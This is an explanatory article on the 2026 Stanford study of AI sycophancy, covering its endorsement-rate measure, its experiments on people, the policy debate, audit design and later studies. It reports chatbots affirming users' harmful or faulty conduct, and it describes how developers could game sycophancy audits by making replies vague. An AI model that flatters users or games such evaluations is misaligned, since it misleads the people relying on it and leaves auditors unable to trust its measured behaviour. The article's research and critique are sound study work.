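# The public debate over AI sycophancy after the 2026 Stanford study in Science

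## What did the Stanford study find, and who reacted?

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the situation warrants. People mostly encounter it in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text how to produce more text. The flattery matters mainly because many people now ask chatbots about their quarrels and break-ups, as well as using them to look up facts and fix spreadsheets. In one survey, nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person. In another, nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

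Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* on 26 March, that leading chatbots approve of what their users have done far more often than people do. They also found that people who receive that approval become more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. Five of the six authors are at Stanford University and the sixth is at Carnegie Mellon. They concluded that the market would not fix the problem and that regulators should step in, which is a large part of why the study drew so much comment.

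The team had released a preprint in October 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It has one fewer experiment than the Science version, but its appendices contain the raw counts, which matter for interpreting the study's most famous number.

Earlier researchers had mostly studied sycophancy as agreement with a factual claim, such as a user's assertion that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues use the broader term "social sycophancy" to mean affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you." A test for factual agreement would miss this because the reply literally disagrees with the user, even though it tells them something pleasant without good grounds. Social sycophancy is also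 harder to detect than the factual kind, since there is no correct answer to check against when a user asks whether they behaved well towards their sister.

### Study 1: how often chatbots approve

Lacking an answer key, the team compared chatbots with people. Their measure is the action endorsement rate. Take all the replies to a set of prompts, keep those that clearly approve or clearly disapprove of what the user did, and work out the share that approve:

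$$\text{action endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{approving replies}}{\text{approving replies} + \text{disapproving replies}}$$

The same rate for human replies is the human baseline.

The team had tens of thousands of replies, too many to read by hand, so it used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each one as disapproving, explicitly approving, implicitly approving (for instance, helping with a plan without comment), or neutral. To check the labels, two trained students labelled a sample of 800 replies. Using all four labels, the students agreed only 49% of the time, mostly because implicit approval and neutrality were hard to tell apart. They agreed 84% of the time on explicit approval versus disapproval, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs well. The team therefore left the implicit and neutral categories out of its main measure.

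On the advice questions, for example, GPT-4o, here one of the chatbots being tested, gave 577 approving replies, 55 disapproving ones and 2,349 that were not clearly either. Excluding the unclear replies, it approved in 577 of 632, or 91%. Human advisers gave 369 approving replies and 574 disapproving ones, for an approval rate of 39%.

The team tested 11 models in this way. Four were proprietary: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other seven, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so the results describe the chatbots of that year. The team used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the 2025 update that drew a public backlash for excessive flattery.

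Each model answered prompts from three datasets.

The first dataset consists of 3,027 open-ended questions about personal matters that the team gathered from earlier research on advice. Each question came with a human answer, either the top-voted reply on the discussion site Reddit or a professional advice columnist's reply. This is the only one of the three datasets with a human baseline that could have taken any value, and that baseline was 39%.

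The second set consists of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The team selected posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree branch. The top human commenter replied that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared the poster and called the intention to tidy up "commendable". On average, the 11 models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The models could give only a one-word verdict in this test. When the team let them answer freely, the average was 56%, so the one-word format doesn't seem to explain the result.

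The third dataset has 6,560 statements in which people mention doing or planning something harmful to themselves or others. The team sorted them into 20 categories, including deception, self-harm, illegality and petty revenge. One writer considers falsely claiming to have posted documents, and another considers pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The average endorsement rate was 47%, but rates varied widely between models. Qwen's model approved in 22% of its clear replies, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 29%, GPT-4o in 67% and DeepSeek in 71%. On the advice questions, the models' rates were all high and much closer together.

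### What "49% more often" means

The study's best-known finding, which Cheng and colleagues state in their abstract, is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". News outlets picked up the figure at once. Fortune ran the headline *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a model is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's point of view.

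The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points, although the abstract's wording suggests a relative increase. If people approve in 39 cases out of 100, chatbots would approve in about 87. A relative increase would put chatbots at only about 58 (39 × 1.49).

An average that includes the Reddit result must be in percentage points. The human baseline for the Reddit posts is 0%, because the team kept only posts on which the human verdict was against the poster, and no percentage increase on zero can produce 51%. This fits the caption to the paper's main figure, which describes the label on each bar as the "difference" from the human baseline.

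For the advice questions, the preprint's figures indicate that the 48% reported in the Science paper is a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. Cheng and colleagues list rates for all 11 models, from 77% for the smaller Mistral model to 94% for DeepSeek. The mean is 87.4%, which is 48.3 points above the human rate of 39.1%. A 48% relative increase would put the models' average at about 58%, far below the rate of any model tested.

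| Advice questions | Human baseline | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| If "49%" were a relative increase | 39% | about 58% |
| If it is a gap in percentage points | 39% | about 87% |
| Mean of the 11 models in the preprint | 39% | 87% |

It is less clear how the 48 became a 49. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the figure covers the advice questions and the Reddit posts together. The plain average of 48 and 51 is 49.5, and including the 47% for harmful statements brings it to 48.7. Both results are close to 49, and both are averages of percentage-point gaps.

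The popular version of the number understates the finding, because on ordinary requests for advice the chatbots' endorsement rate was more than twice the human rate. A later paper, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), also defines sycophancy on these advice questions as the difference between the model's rate and the human rate. It reports an average gap of 17.8 points in the models the researchers set out to improve, well below 48. They Tested different, mostly small models and used a different model as judge, so the lower figure isn't evidence that chatbots in general have become more candid.

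The 87% is also a share of only the replies that gave a clear verdict, and most replies gave none. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of answers to the advice questions fell into the two categories that the team set aside, as did 68% of the human answers. The figure therefore does not mean that a chatbot approves of what its user did in 87% of conversations.

The preprint's counts allow the same comparison across all replies, including vague ones. The models explicitly approved in about 25% of their replies and disapproved in about 3%, while people approved in about 12% and disapproved in about 19%. The models therefore approved about twice as often as people did, but disapproved only about a sixth as often. Much of what the endorsement rate measures is this lack of criticism, which the word "flattery" somewhat obscures.

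### Three experiments on people

To test whether the high endorsement rate affected people, the team ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. All three were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses and planned analyses in a public registry before the data came in. Readers can compare the plan with the published results, which makes it hard for researchers to run many analyses and report only the ones that worked.

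In the first experiment (study 2a, 804 people), each participant read one of four dilemmas and imagined being the narrator. The team had adapted the dilemmas from Reddit posts where the community blamed the poster but GPT-4o did not. In one, the narrator tells relatives about a pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after the host's wife has had a miscarriage. Each participant then read an AI reply. The team randomly varied whether the reply backed the narrator or found the narrator in the wrong and, independently, whether its tone was warm and chatty or neutral. Afterwards, participants wrote a message to the other person in the story and rated several statements on scales from 1 to 7. The team combined three of these ratings, on whether participants should apologise, do something to make it better and change something about themselves, into a measure of repair intention, the study's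 main measure of goodwill.

The second experiment (study 2b, 801 people) reused the neutral-toned replies and varied their stated author. Half of the participants believed a person had written the reply, and half believed an AI had. An AI wrote all the replies.

In study 3, which came closest to ordinary use, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The team screened for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, such as leaving a sibling off a party list. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. One version treated the user's conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treated it as the opposite, but both stayed polite. To check whether the flattering version was exaggerated, the team gave the same conversations to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed users at rates much closer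 to the flattering version's than to the critical version's.

The table gives the change in average score for people who got the flattering reply, compared with people who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|
| 2a: imagined conflict, tone varied (N = 804) | up 62% (+2.04 points) | down 28% (−1.45 points) |
| 2b: imagined conflict, label varied (N = 801) | up 43% (+1.53 points) | down 21% (−1.03 points) |
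| 3: own conflict, live chat (N = 800) | up 25% (+1.04 points) | down 10% (−0.49 points) |

A 10% fall in repair intention means that the average rating fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval roughly a quarter to three quarters of a point), not that one person in ten gave up on apologising. Rough averages can also be worked out from the table. In study 2a, belief in being right went from about 3.3 to about 5.3, crossing the midpoint of the scale, so the typical reader of a flattering reply ended up leaning towards being right rather than wrong. In the live chat, people already leaned towards their own side, and the flattering chatbot moved the average from about 4.2 to 5.2.

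The effects are smallest where the conflict was the participant's own. That seems natural, since people know a lot about their own quarrels that a chatbot can't talk them out of. The bottom row is the most relevant to what happens outside the laboratory. But it compares a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one and includes no neutral version, which limits what one can infer about flattery alone.

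The team also looked at the letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one. This is the most concrete result in the paper because it is based on what people wrote rather than on ratings. But Cheng and colleagues label the analysis exploratory, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main measures.

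Neither a chatty tone nor an AI label made a detectable difference to these outcomes. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less but were influenced just as much. If that holds up, labeling advice as AI-written would do little to reduce its influence. The team found a possible mechanism in the live chats, where the flattering chatbot invited users to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than a tenth of its messages, much less often than the critical version did.

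Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the model behind them more. Their average rating of how likely they were to return with similar questions was 13% higher. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez describes this as 13% more participants wanting to return, but the figure is again a difference in average ratings. The researchers therefore worry that if flattery brings users back, a company that measures its success by use has little reason to remove it.

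The preprint offers fairly thin support for another widely repeated claim, that users cannot tell a flattering chatbot from a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written reflections for remarks that the AI was objective or unbiased, and found them in 7% of reflections on the flattering model and 8% of those on the critical one. Participants may have failed to notice the difference, but it could equally be that few people comment on objectivity unless asked.

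### The reactions

In their first public responses, scientists mostly accepted the findings and debated their implications. A letter in reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, treated the causal link as established and attributed it to optimising models for user satisfaction.

The debate over the study almost immediately became mixed up with a separate argument. Two days after the study came out, the Financial Times ran John Burn-Murdoch's more optimistic column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which argued that chatbots, unlike social media, nudge people away from political extremes and towards the views of experts. The column was not a reply to the Stanford study. Burn-Murdoch explains that it tests a theory of chatbots as "depolarising and technocratising" on survey data he had already used the year before, and that the work took him the week before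 publication. "Technocratising" means shifting influence over public opinion back towards experts. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces it to an essay by Dan Williams dated 3 March, more than three weeks before the Science paper.

Commentators still discussed the two together, which is understandable because a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear seems unlikely to talk them out of extreme opinions. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, a Chicago Tribune commentary from later in 2026, Brady and Finkel cite sycophancy as a reason to doubt the column and add that advertising in chatbots will make matters worse.

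The main events, in order:

- **26 March 2026:** Science publishes the study together with a commentary by the social psychologist Anat Perry, *In defense of social friction* (2026).
- **28 March:** The Financial Times publishes Burn-Murdoch's column.
- **31 March:** Fortune reports the study against the background of a White House proposal to override state AI laws.
- **5 April:** James Rosen-Birch, in UnHerd (2026), attacks the column's method and accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which he defines in nearly the same words as the Science paper.
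- **10 April:** The Financial Times releases its video on the subject.
- **13 April:** The security expert Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), calls sycophancy a design decision by companies and compares it with the failure to regulate social media.
- **5 August:** Laperruque (2026), in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, quotes the study in a warning about AI tools for police and prosecutors.
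- **12 August:** The National Association of Attorneys General, whose members are the chief legal officers of the US states, takes up sycophancy in a technology briefing, NAAG (2026).
- **October:** Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, with Cheng among them, publish a training method that reduces social sycophancy.

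## What did the authors and other experts ask for?

Cheng and colleagues make four separate policy requests in one paragraph near the end of the Science paper. Their data support some of these requests better than others. News coverage mostly reduced the paragraph to a call for regulation.

### The four proposals

Cheng and colleagues want accountability rules to recognise sycophancy as a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm". It differs from the dramatic harms that usually draw attention to chatbots, such as delusions or suicides among vulnerable users. In the study, an ordinary person comes away a bit too sure of being right and doesn't apologise, which would be hard to pursue under rules written for catastrophes. But the proposal is more a principle than a rule, because Cheng and colleagues don't say how much flattery would count as harm, which agency would be in charge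 or who would be liable.

Their most concrete proposal is the pre-deployment behavioural audit, a test before release of how a model behaves towards users. They write that regulators "could require" such audits, using measures like the action endorsement rate. The audits would cover both how common sycophancy is in a model and its "potential to reinforce harmful self-views". An automated test can measure how common sycophancy is, but measuring its effect on people's view of themselves would take an experiment with human participants, like the team's live chats with 800 people. Repeating that for every new model would be slow and expensive.

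Cheng and colleagues want developers' training aims to go beyond short-term user satisfaction and include "long-term social outcomes". Developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of individual replies, and the study's participants rated flattering replies higher. People can rate a reply in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether, for example, a user made up with their sister. Cheng and colleagues don't specify what developers should measure instead.

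They also suggest warnings and education for users, modelled on "inoculation" against misinformation, in which people see a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they can spot it later. This proposal has the least support in the study, where flattery swayed participants just as much when they believed an AI had written it. The team didn't test a warning that the AI tends to take the user's side, which is different from a label that identifies the author as an AI. Such a warning might help, because flattery had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, and a warning could make it seem less so. This is a guess, since the team measured how objective the adviser seemed but did not vary it.

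Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University that users already know chatbots flatter them but don't realize how the flattery changes them. If he is right, people would learn little from a course that only teaches them that chatbots flatter.

### Who asked for law, and who for better design

Jurafsky called most directly for legal rules. He said sycophancy is a safety issue that, like any other, needs "regulation and oversight", and asked for "stricter standards" to stop "morally unsafe models" from spreading. Myra Cheng, the lead author, mostly advised users not to use AI as a substitute for people for this kind of help. She repeated this advice a month later in an NPR interview, published by Michigan Public as *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), and added that companies and policymakers should fix the problem together.

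With reporters, the authors talked more about engineering fixes, which companies could adopt without a law. O'Brien (2026) reports in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA' documenting its sociopathic advice* that Cheng said companies might have to retrain their systems to prefer different answers. A simpler fix would be to have the chatbot begin its reply with "Wait a minute", which the team had found makes a model more critical. Her co-author Cinoo Lee imagined a chatbot that also asks what the other person might be feeling, or that tells the user to close the app and have the conversation in person. O'Brien also describes a working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, which shows that chatbots are less sycophantic if they first turn the user's statement into a question.

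Most outside experts made no legal demands. Anat Perry of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem wrote *In defense of social friction*, a commentary that accompanied the study. She uses "social friction" to mean the discomfort of hearing from other people that one has behaved badly. She told Scientific American that it feels unpleasant "but we learn from it", and that people who get distorted feedback from a chatbot lose some of their ability to navigate the real social world. She explained why the harm matters but made no legal demand in the interview. Katherine Atwell of Northeastern University fears that people will default to chatbots over other people, and the ethicist Cody Turner of Bentley University objects that flattery deprives people of the truth, but neither made a legal demand.

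Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily* included comments from two Spanish computer scientists. Pablo Haya Coll called for more responsible design, and Mikel Galar wanted developers and evaluators to take sycophancy into account. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told NPR that the technology changes in weeks while laws can take years to pass.

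Among these experts, the explicit demand for regulation came from the study's own authors, though that may partly reflect what journalists asked the others. The demand is also fairly modest compared with some earlier ones. In November 2025, Georgetown Law (2025) published a list of measures that included recalling chatbots whose makers could not curb dangerous sycophancy, making named executives responsible for the problem, and publishing who had authorised each release.

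### How an audit would work

Cheng and colleagues name the audit's measure but don't give a procedure. The steps below follow their method for testing models, and all the numbers are invented.

1. **Choose the prompts.** An auditor gathers 1,000 questions in which people describe something they have done or plan to do.
2. **Collect the replies.** The auditor sends each question to the chatbot and saves the answer.
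3. **Classify them.** A second AI model, the judge, labels each reply as approving, disapproving or neither, and people check a sample of its labels. Here the judge finds 300 approving replies, 100 disapproving ones and 600 that are neither.
4. **Compute the rate.** Of the 400 clear verdicts, 300 approve, so the action endorsement rate is 75%.
5. **Compare it with a human baseline.** Strangers on an advice forum approved in 40% of their clear answers to the same questions. The chatbot is 35 points higher.
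6. **Apply a limit.** The regulator allows a gap of up to 20 points, so the chatbot fails.

The verdict depends heavily on whom the auditor picks for step 5. The chatbot's replies, its 75% rate and the 20-point limit are the same throughout this table.

| Source of the human baseline (invented) | Human rate | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers on an advice forum | 40% | 35 points | fails |
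| Paid online workers | 50% | 25 points | fails |
| The users' close friends | 60% | 15 points | passes |

Using the study's figures for advice questions, all 11 models would fail a limit of 20 points above the human baseline, because the baseline was 39% and the lowest model's rate was 77%. The baseline would have to be at least 57% for even that model to pass. The 20-point limit is also arbitrary, and a regulator would need a reason to choose it over 10 or 30.

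A very strict limit also has a drawback. In a letter to Science on 16 July, Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, wrote that reducing sycophancy could also make chatbots seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

### Who decides what counts as wrong conduct?

In the letter, Meng also objected to the baseline, arguing that top-voted comments and expert columns may not resemble the way people respond to each other in real life, and that people flatter each other too. This is a fair objection, because a stranger on Reddit can tell someone that they behaved badly without risking a friendship.

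In their published response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the authors concede that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play, and that users often expect one system to be an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at once. Any single baseline is therefore "an imperfect comparison point". They defend using uninvolved strangers as a baseline, arguing that people often see AI systems as neutral, and report that judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They say it is an open question whether friends and relatives would look more like the chatbots or less.

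That is a reasonable answer for a scientific paper, since readers can see which baseline the researchers used and take it into account when interpreting the results. It is harder to accept in a regulation, where a company's product launch could depend on the choice of baseline. The participants and the Reddit community also have particular norms. Cheng and colleagues warn that their results probably reflect dominant American norms, so a European or Indian regulator could not simply adopt their baseline.

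Researchers can rely less on outside judges if they compare a model's own judgments of the same conflict. Klem and Peters (2026) did this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using a test adapted from earlier work by Cheng's team. They took 1,000 Reddit conflicts and paired each with a version that tells the same story from the other party's side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. The model sees each version separately and must say whether the narrator is at fault. If it says neither narrator is at fault, the researchers count the pair as sycophantic.

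An auditor can score this test without deciding who was right about the dinner, but the test still involves judgment. It allows only two verdicts, so a model that finds neither the mother nor the teenager at fault gets the same mark as a model that sides with whoever is speaking. The two versions also stress different facts, which might justify different answers. Still, neutrality is not a very convincing explanation if a model clears both sides in most pairs and the pairs come from conflicts where the community blamed one side.

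### Can developers train to the test?

Developers can probably pass such a test without making their chatbots more critical, because the endorsement rate leaves out vague replies. Suppose the chatbot in the invented example failed, and its developer trained it to turn 200 of its 300 approving replies into vague ones. The judge would then find 100 approvals and 100 disapprovals. The rate would drop to 50%, only 10 points above the strangers' baseline, and the chatbot would pass without criticising any more users than before.

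Those users might not notice any difference either, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. An audit could close this loophole by also measuring what share of all a model's replies, including vague ones, express disapproval. A developer could then optimize for that measure, perhaps by making the chatbot criticize people at random.

Keeping the prompts secret would make it harder to train on them. But a secret list has to contain the questions on which a particular model goes wrong, and *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) suggests that these questions differ a lot between models, even closely related ones. The study covered 741 checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training) across 30 open models.

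Each trial starts with a short first-person story, such as one in which the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagrees, asks "Are you sure?" or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Models sometimes change their verdict even after a neutral remark, so the researchers count only the extra changes that come with pressure.

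When a user disagreed about the peanut story, the chance that a model called Hermes-3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own chat model, built from the same base model, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. Averages can hide this kind of difference. Two models might change their verdicts under disagreement equally often overall but on quite different stories, so an auditor with a short list of prompts could easily detect the problem in one model and miss it in the other.

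Huang and Cai then tested how an auditor might find the prompts on which a model yields most to pushback. For an open model called Tülu-3 70B, they tried to identify the top fifth. Choosing at random would get about 20% of the picks right. Choosing the items on which a sibling model yielded most got 50% right, and using the model's own checkpoint from the preceding stage of training got 90%. An auditor would therefore want the developer's unreleased checkpoints, which only the company can provide for a closed model like ChatGPT. The tests used sets of 240 English prompts with two possible answers, and measured yielding to pushback, not unprompted approval. The 90% might well be lower for open-ended advice.

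OpenAI's experience in 2025 is a warning against relying on automated scores alone. Before it released the version of GPT-4o that users found absurdly flattering, its automated tests of behaviour "generally looked good", according to a company account quoted by the programmer Willison. But some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The automated tests may not have measured sycophancy specifically, so a dedicated audit might have done better.

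### Does testing the bare model test the product?

Researchers usually reach a model through its API, an interface that lets a program send it questions directly. The public mostly uses a website or an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, safety filters or a memory of earlier chats. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through the API.

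To see whether this matters, they gave four chatbots the same prompts both ways and collected 57,000 replies. Besides the two-sided test, they used 1,000 Reddit posts where the community had blamed the poster. A judge model checked whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's account of the situation. The table shows the share of sycophantic results across all four measures.

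| Chatbot | Through the API | On the public website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

If a regulator set a limit of 50% on this score (another invented number), Claude and Gemini would pass when tested through the API but fail on the website that people use. The website does not always do worse, so an auditor could not just add a correction to the API result. In the two-sided test, DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43.0% on its website, while ChatGPT was 24 points worse on its website.

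The combined scores need careful reading because they count softened criticism, which can be ordinary politeness, together with absolving both sides of a quarrel, which is much harder to defend. Klem and Peters also couldn't tell which feature of the websites caused the differences. The one earlier comparison they found, by Kirgis and colleagues, had different results. It covered only OpenAI models and measured open praise in long conversations. GPT-4o gave somewhat stronger praise through the API than in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 showed practically no difference. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things in different models. Both make it risky to certify a product based on an API test.

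There is another gap when a model works in several steps. Agentic scaffolding is software that lets a model plan, use tools and revise its work in response to feedback, and each round of feedback gives the model another chance to give in to the user. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) tried to measure this by asking six models from 2024 and 2025 whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The task had four versions, for a total of 4,800 judgments: a single question, a follow-up of "Are you sure?", a follow-up in which the user contradicted the model, and a round of self-criticism. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of the answers, depending on the model, while contradicting the model changed 15.5% to 34%.

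These numbers are weak evidence. Jittham's main measure is the share of reviews that a model calls truthful. The text says this share rose by 12.8 points when users contradicted the model, but the figures in the paper's table average 11.2. The share is also an odd measure of agreement, since the user sometimes argued that a review was fake. The accuracy figures are inconsistent too. On average, the models gave up a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. The experiment also didn't include any real scaffolding, only follow-up messages.

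The underlying worry is still reasonable. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that in her research sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a person talks to a model. She also said that small changes of wording in the Reddit scenarios can reverse a model's verdict, and she thinks the Stanford figures may be "a bit of a floor". An audit that tests each question only once, in one wording, would miss both effects.

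Even a thorough audit of the finished product would go out of date. Klem and Peters describe their rates as snapshots, and a company can change a chatbot's hidden instructions after release. OpenAI did this in 2025 as a stopgap while it replaced the flattering GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues say their datasets and measures would also allow continuous monitoring, but the audits they propose to regulators would take place only before release.

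## How strong is the evidence behind the call for regulation?

Cheng and colleagues' four requests rest on two findings. The first, that chatbots approve of their users more readily than strangers do, has held up well. The evidence is much weaker for the second, that this approval harms relationships. It comes from comparing flattery with criticism, using ratings that people gave just after a single conversation or reply. Later experiments with a neutral chatbot have found smaller and less consistent effects.

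### Is Reddit a fair yardstick?

Cheng and colleagues list reliance on Reddit as a limitation of the r/AmITheAsshole posts, where the community's verdict supplies the 0% baseline. The same limitation applies to the 39% baseline for ordinary advice, which also comes almost entirely from Reddit. According to the preprint, 2,988 of the 3,027 human answers were top-rated comments from three Reddit forums, and the other 39 came from professional columnists.

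The study's check with paid online workers mostly addresses the concern that Reddit users are unusually harsh. Other evidence does not depend on a human baseline. *When the market asks no price* cites ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark by Cheng's team, in which models affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict in 48% of cases.

The preprint's results are less favourable in one robustness check, which counts approvals as a share of all replies, including vague ones. On that measure, two small models from Mistral and Qwen approved less often than people did on the advice questions. The other nine still approved more often, so the general finding holds for most models.

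It is harder to say whether the human rate is the right target. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues write that their goal is "not to define ideal model behavior". A year later, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, including Cheng, used the human rate on these questions as the ideal, on the principle that a model should endorse users as often as humans do.

### Would the results hold outside the United States?

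All the participants were English speakers in the United States, with a mean age of 38. For the live chat, the team turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits, mostly because they couldn't recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples. Mikel Galar told Science Media Centre Spain that he would like to see the results checked in more diverse samples and broader contexts of use.

The Stanford study reports that the effects persisted after controls for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. This makes it less likely that one unusual subgroup produced the result, but it can't show what would happen in a country with different norms about apology or saving face. The main follow-up on personal advice also recruited Americans, so this objection remains almost entirely unanswered.

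### How much of the effect comes from flattery?

The lack of a neutral condition is the most serious weakness. In the live chat, people who talked to the flattering chatbot scored about half a point lower on repair intention than people who talked to the critical one. Without scores from a neutral chatbot, there is no way to tell whether that gap came entirely from flattery lowering repair intention, entirely from criticism raising it, or from both.

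It is hard to build a chatbot that neither approves nor criticizes, since people tend to read neutral replies as approval. But the critical chatbot had instructions to condemn the user's conduct, and nobody is proposing that companies sell a chatbot like that. For policy, the useful comparison is between today's chatbots and a plausible improved one.

In a related criticism, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the Stanford design cannot show how AI advice affects people compared with no AI advice.

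Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built the missing neutral chatbot. Cheng and Lee are among the authors, so part of the original team is checking its own work. One model wrote a reply without instructions to take any side, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers compared this chatbot with a flattering one in conversations about conflicts. After one conversation, the flattering chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or become worse at taking that person's perspective.

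This result counts against Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that flattery narrows people's attention to their own side. It also suggests that some of the original gap came from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. It isn't a failed replication, though, because blame and perspective-taking are different outcomes from willingness to apologise.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment has a control group that didn't chat with an AI. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning. The control group then decided alone, while the others chatted with either an ordinary AI model or a version instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured whether people who leaned in opposite directions ended up further apart or closer together.

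The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the two groups closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much individual answers vary). Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected the groups to move apart. The more sycophantic version brought them together less, but did not push them further apart than having no chat.

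Conlon and Schwardmann think that users pick up useful information from the chatbot and discount the flattery they have come to expect. That explanation may work less well for a quarrel, because a chatbot has a lot of information about investment, but its only information about someone's sister comes from the person complaining about her. The convergence was no weaker in moral tasks than in the others, which is some evidence against this worry, but sharing money with a stranger is quite different from deciding whether to ring one's sister.

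### Do the effects last?

The Stanford team measured what people said they would do, and no one checked whether they later apologised. The letters participants wrote are the closest evidence of actual behaviour, but they were part of the survey.

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best evidence on longer use. They recruited a sample of Americans to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and assigned 1,364 of them to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

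| Outcome | Flattering compared with neutral | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot for advice | smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | no detectable difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | no detectable difference | −0.08 |
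| Intellectual humility | no detectable difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | no detectable difference | 0.06 |

Of the trial's four primary outcomes, only the preference about whom to ask for advice clearly changed. The paper's title emphasises the drop in social satisfaction, but that was an exploratory measure, and it fell by a fifth of a point. The researchers found no sign that people withdrew from their friends. Repair intention and actual apologies were not among the primary outcomes, so the trial cannot show whether the most famous result of the Science paper lasts.

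The trial may overstate the effects of ordinary use because the researchers chose topics where the user was doing something possibly unwise, so that uncritical support would matter most. It may also understate them, because the chatbot kept no memory between sessions and three weeks is short compared with how long people keep using these products. The researchers say they don't know whether the effects would grow or level off with longer use.

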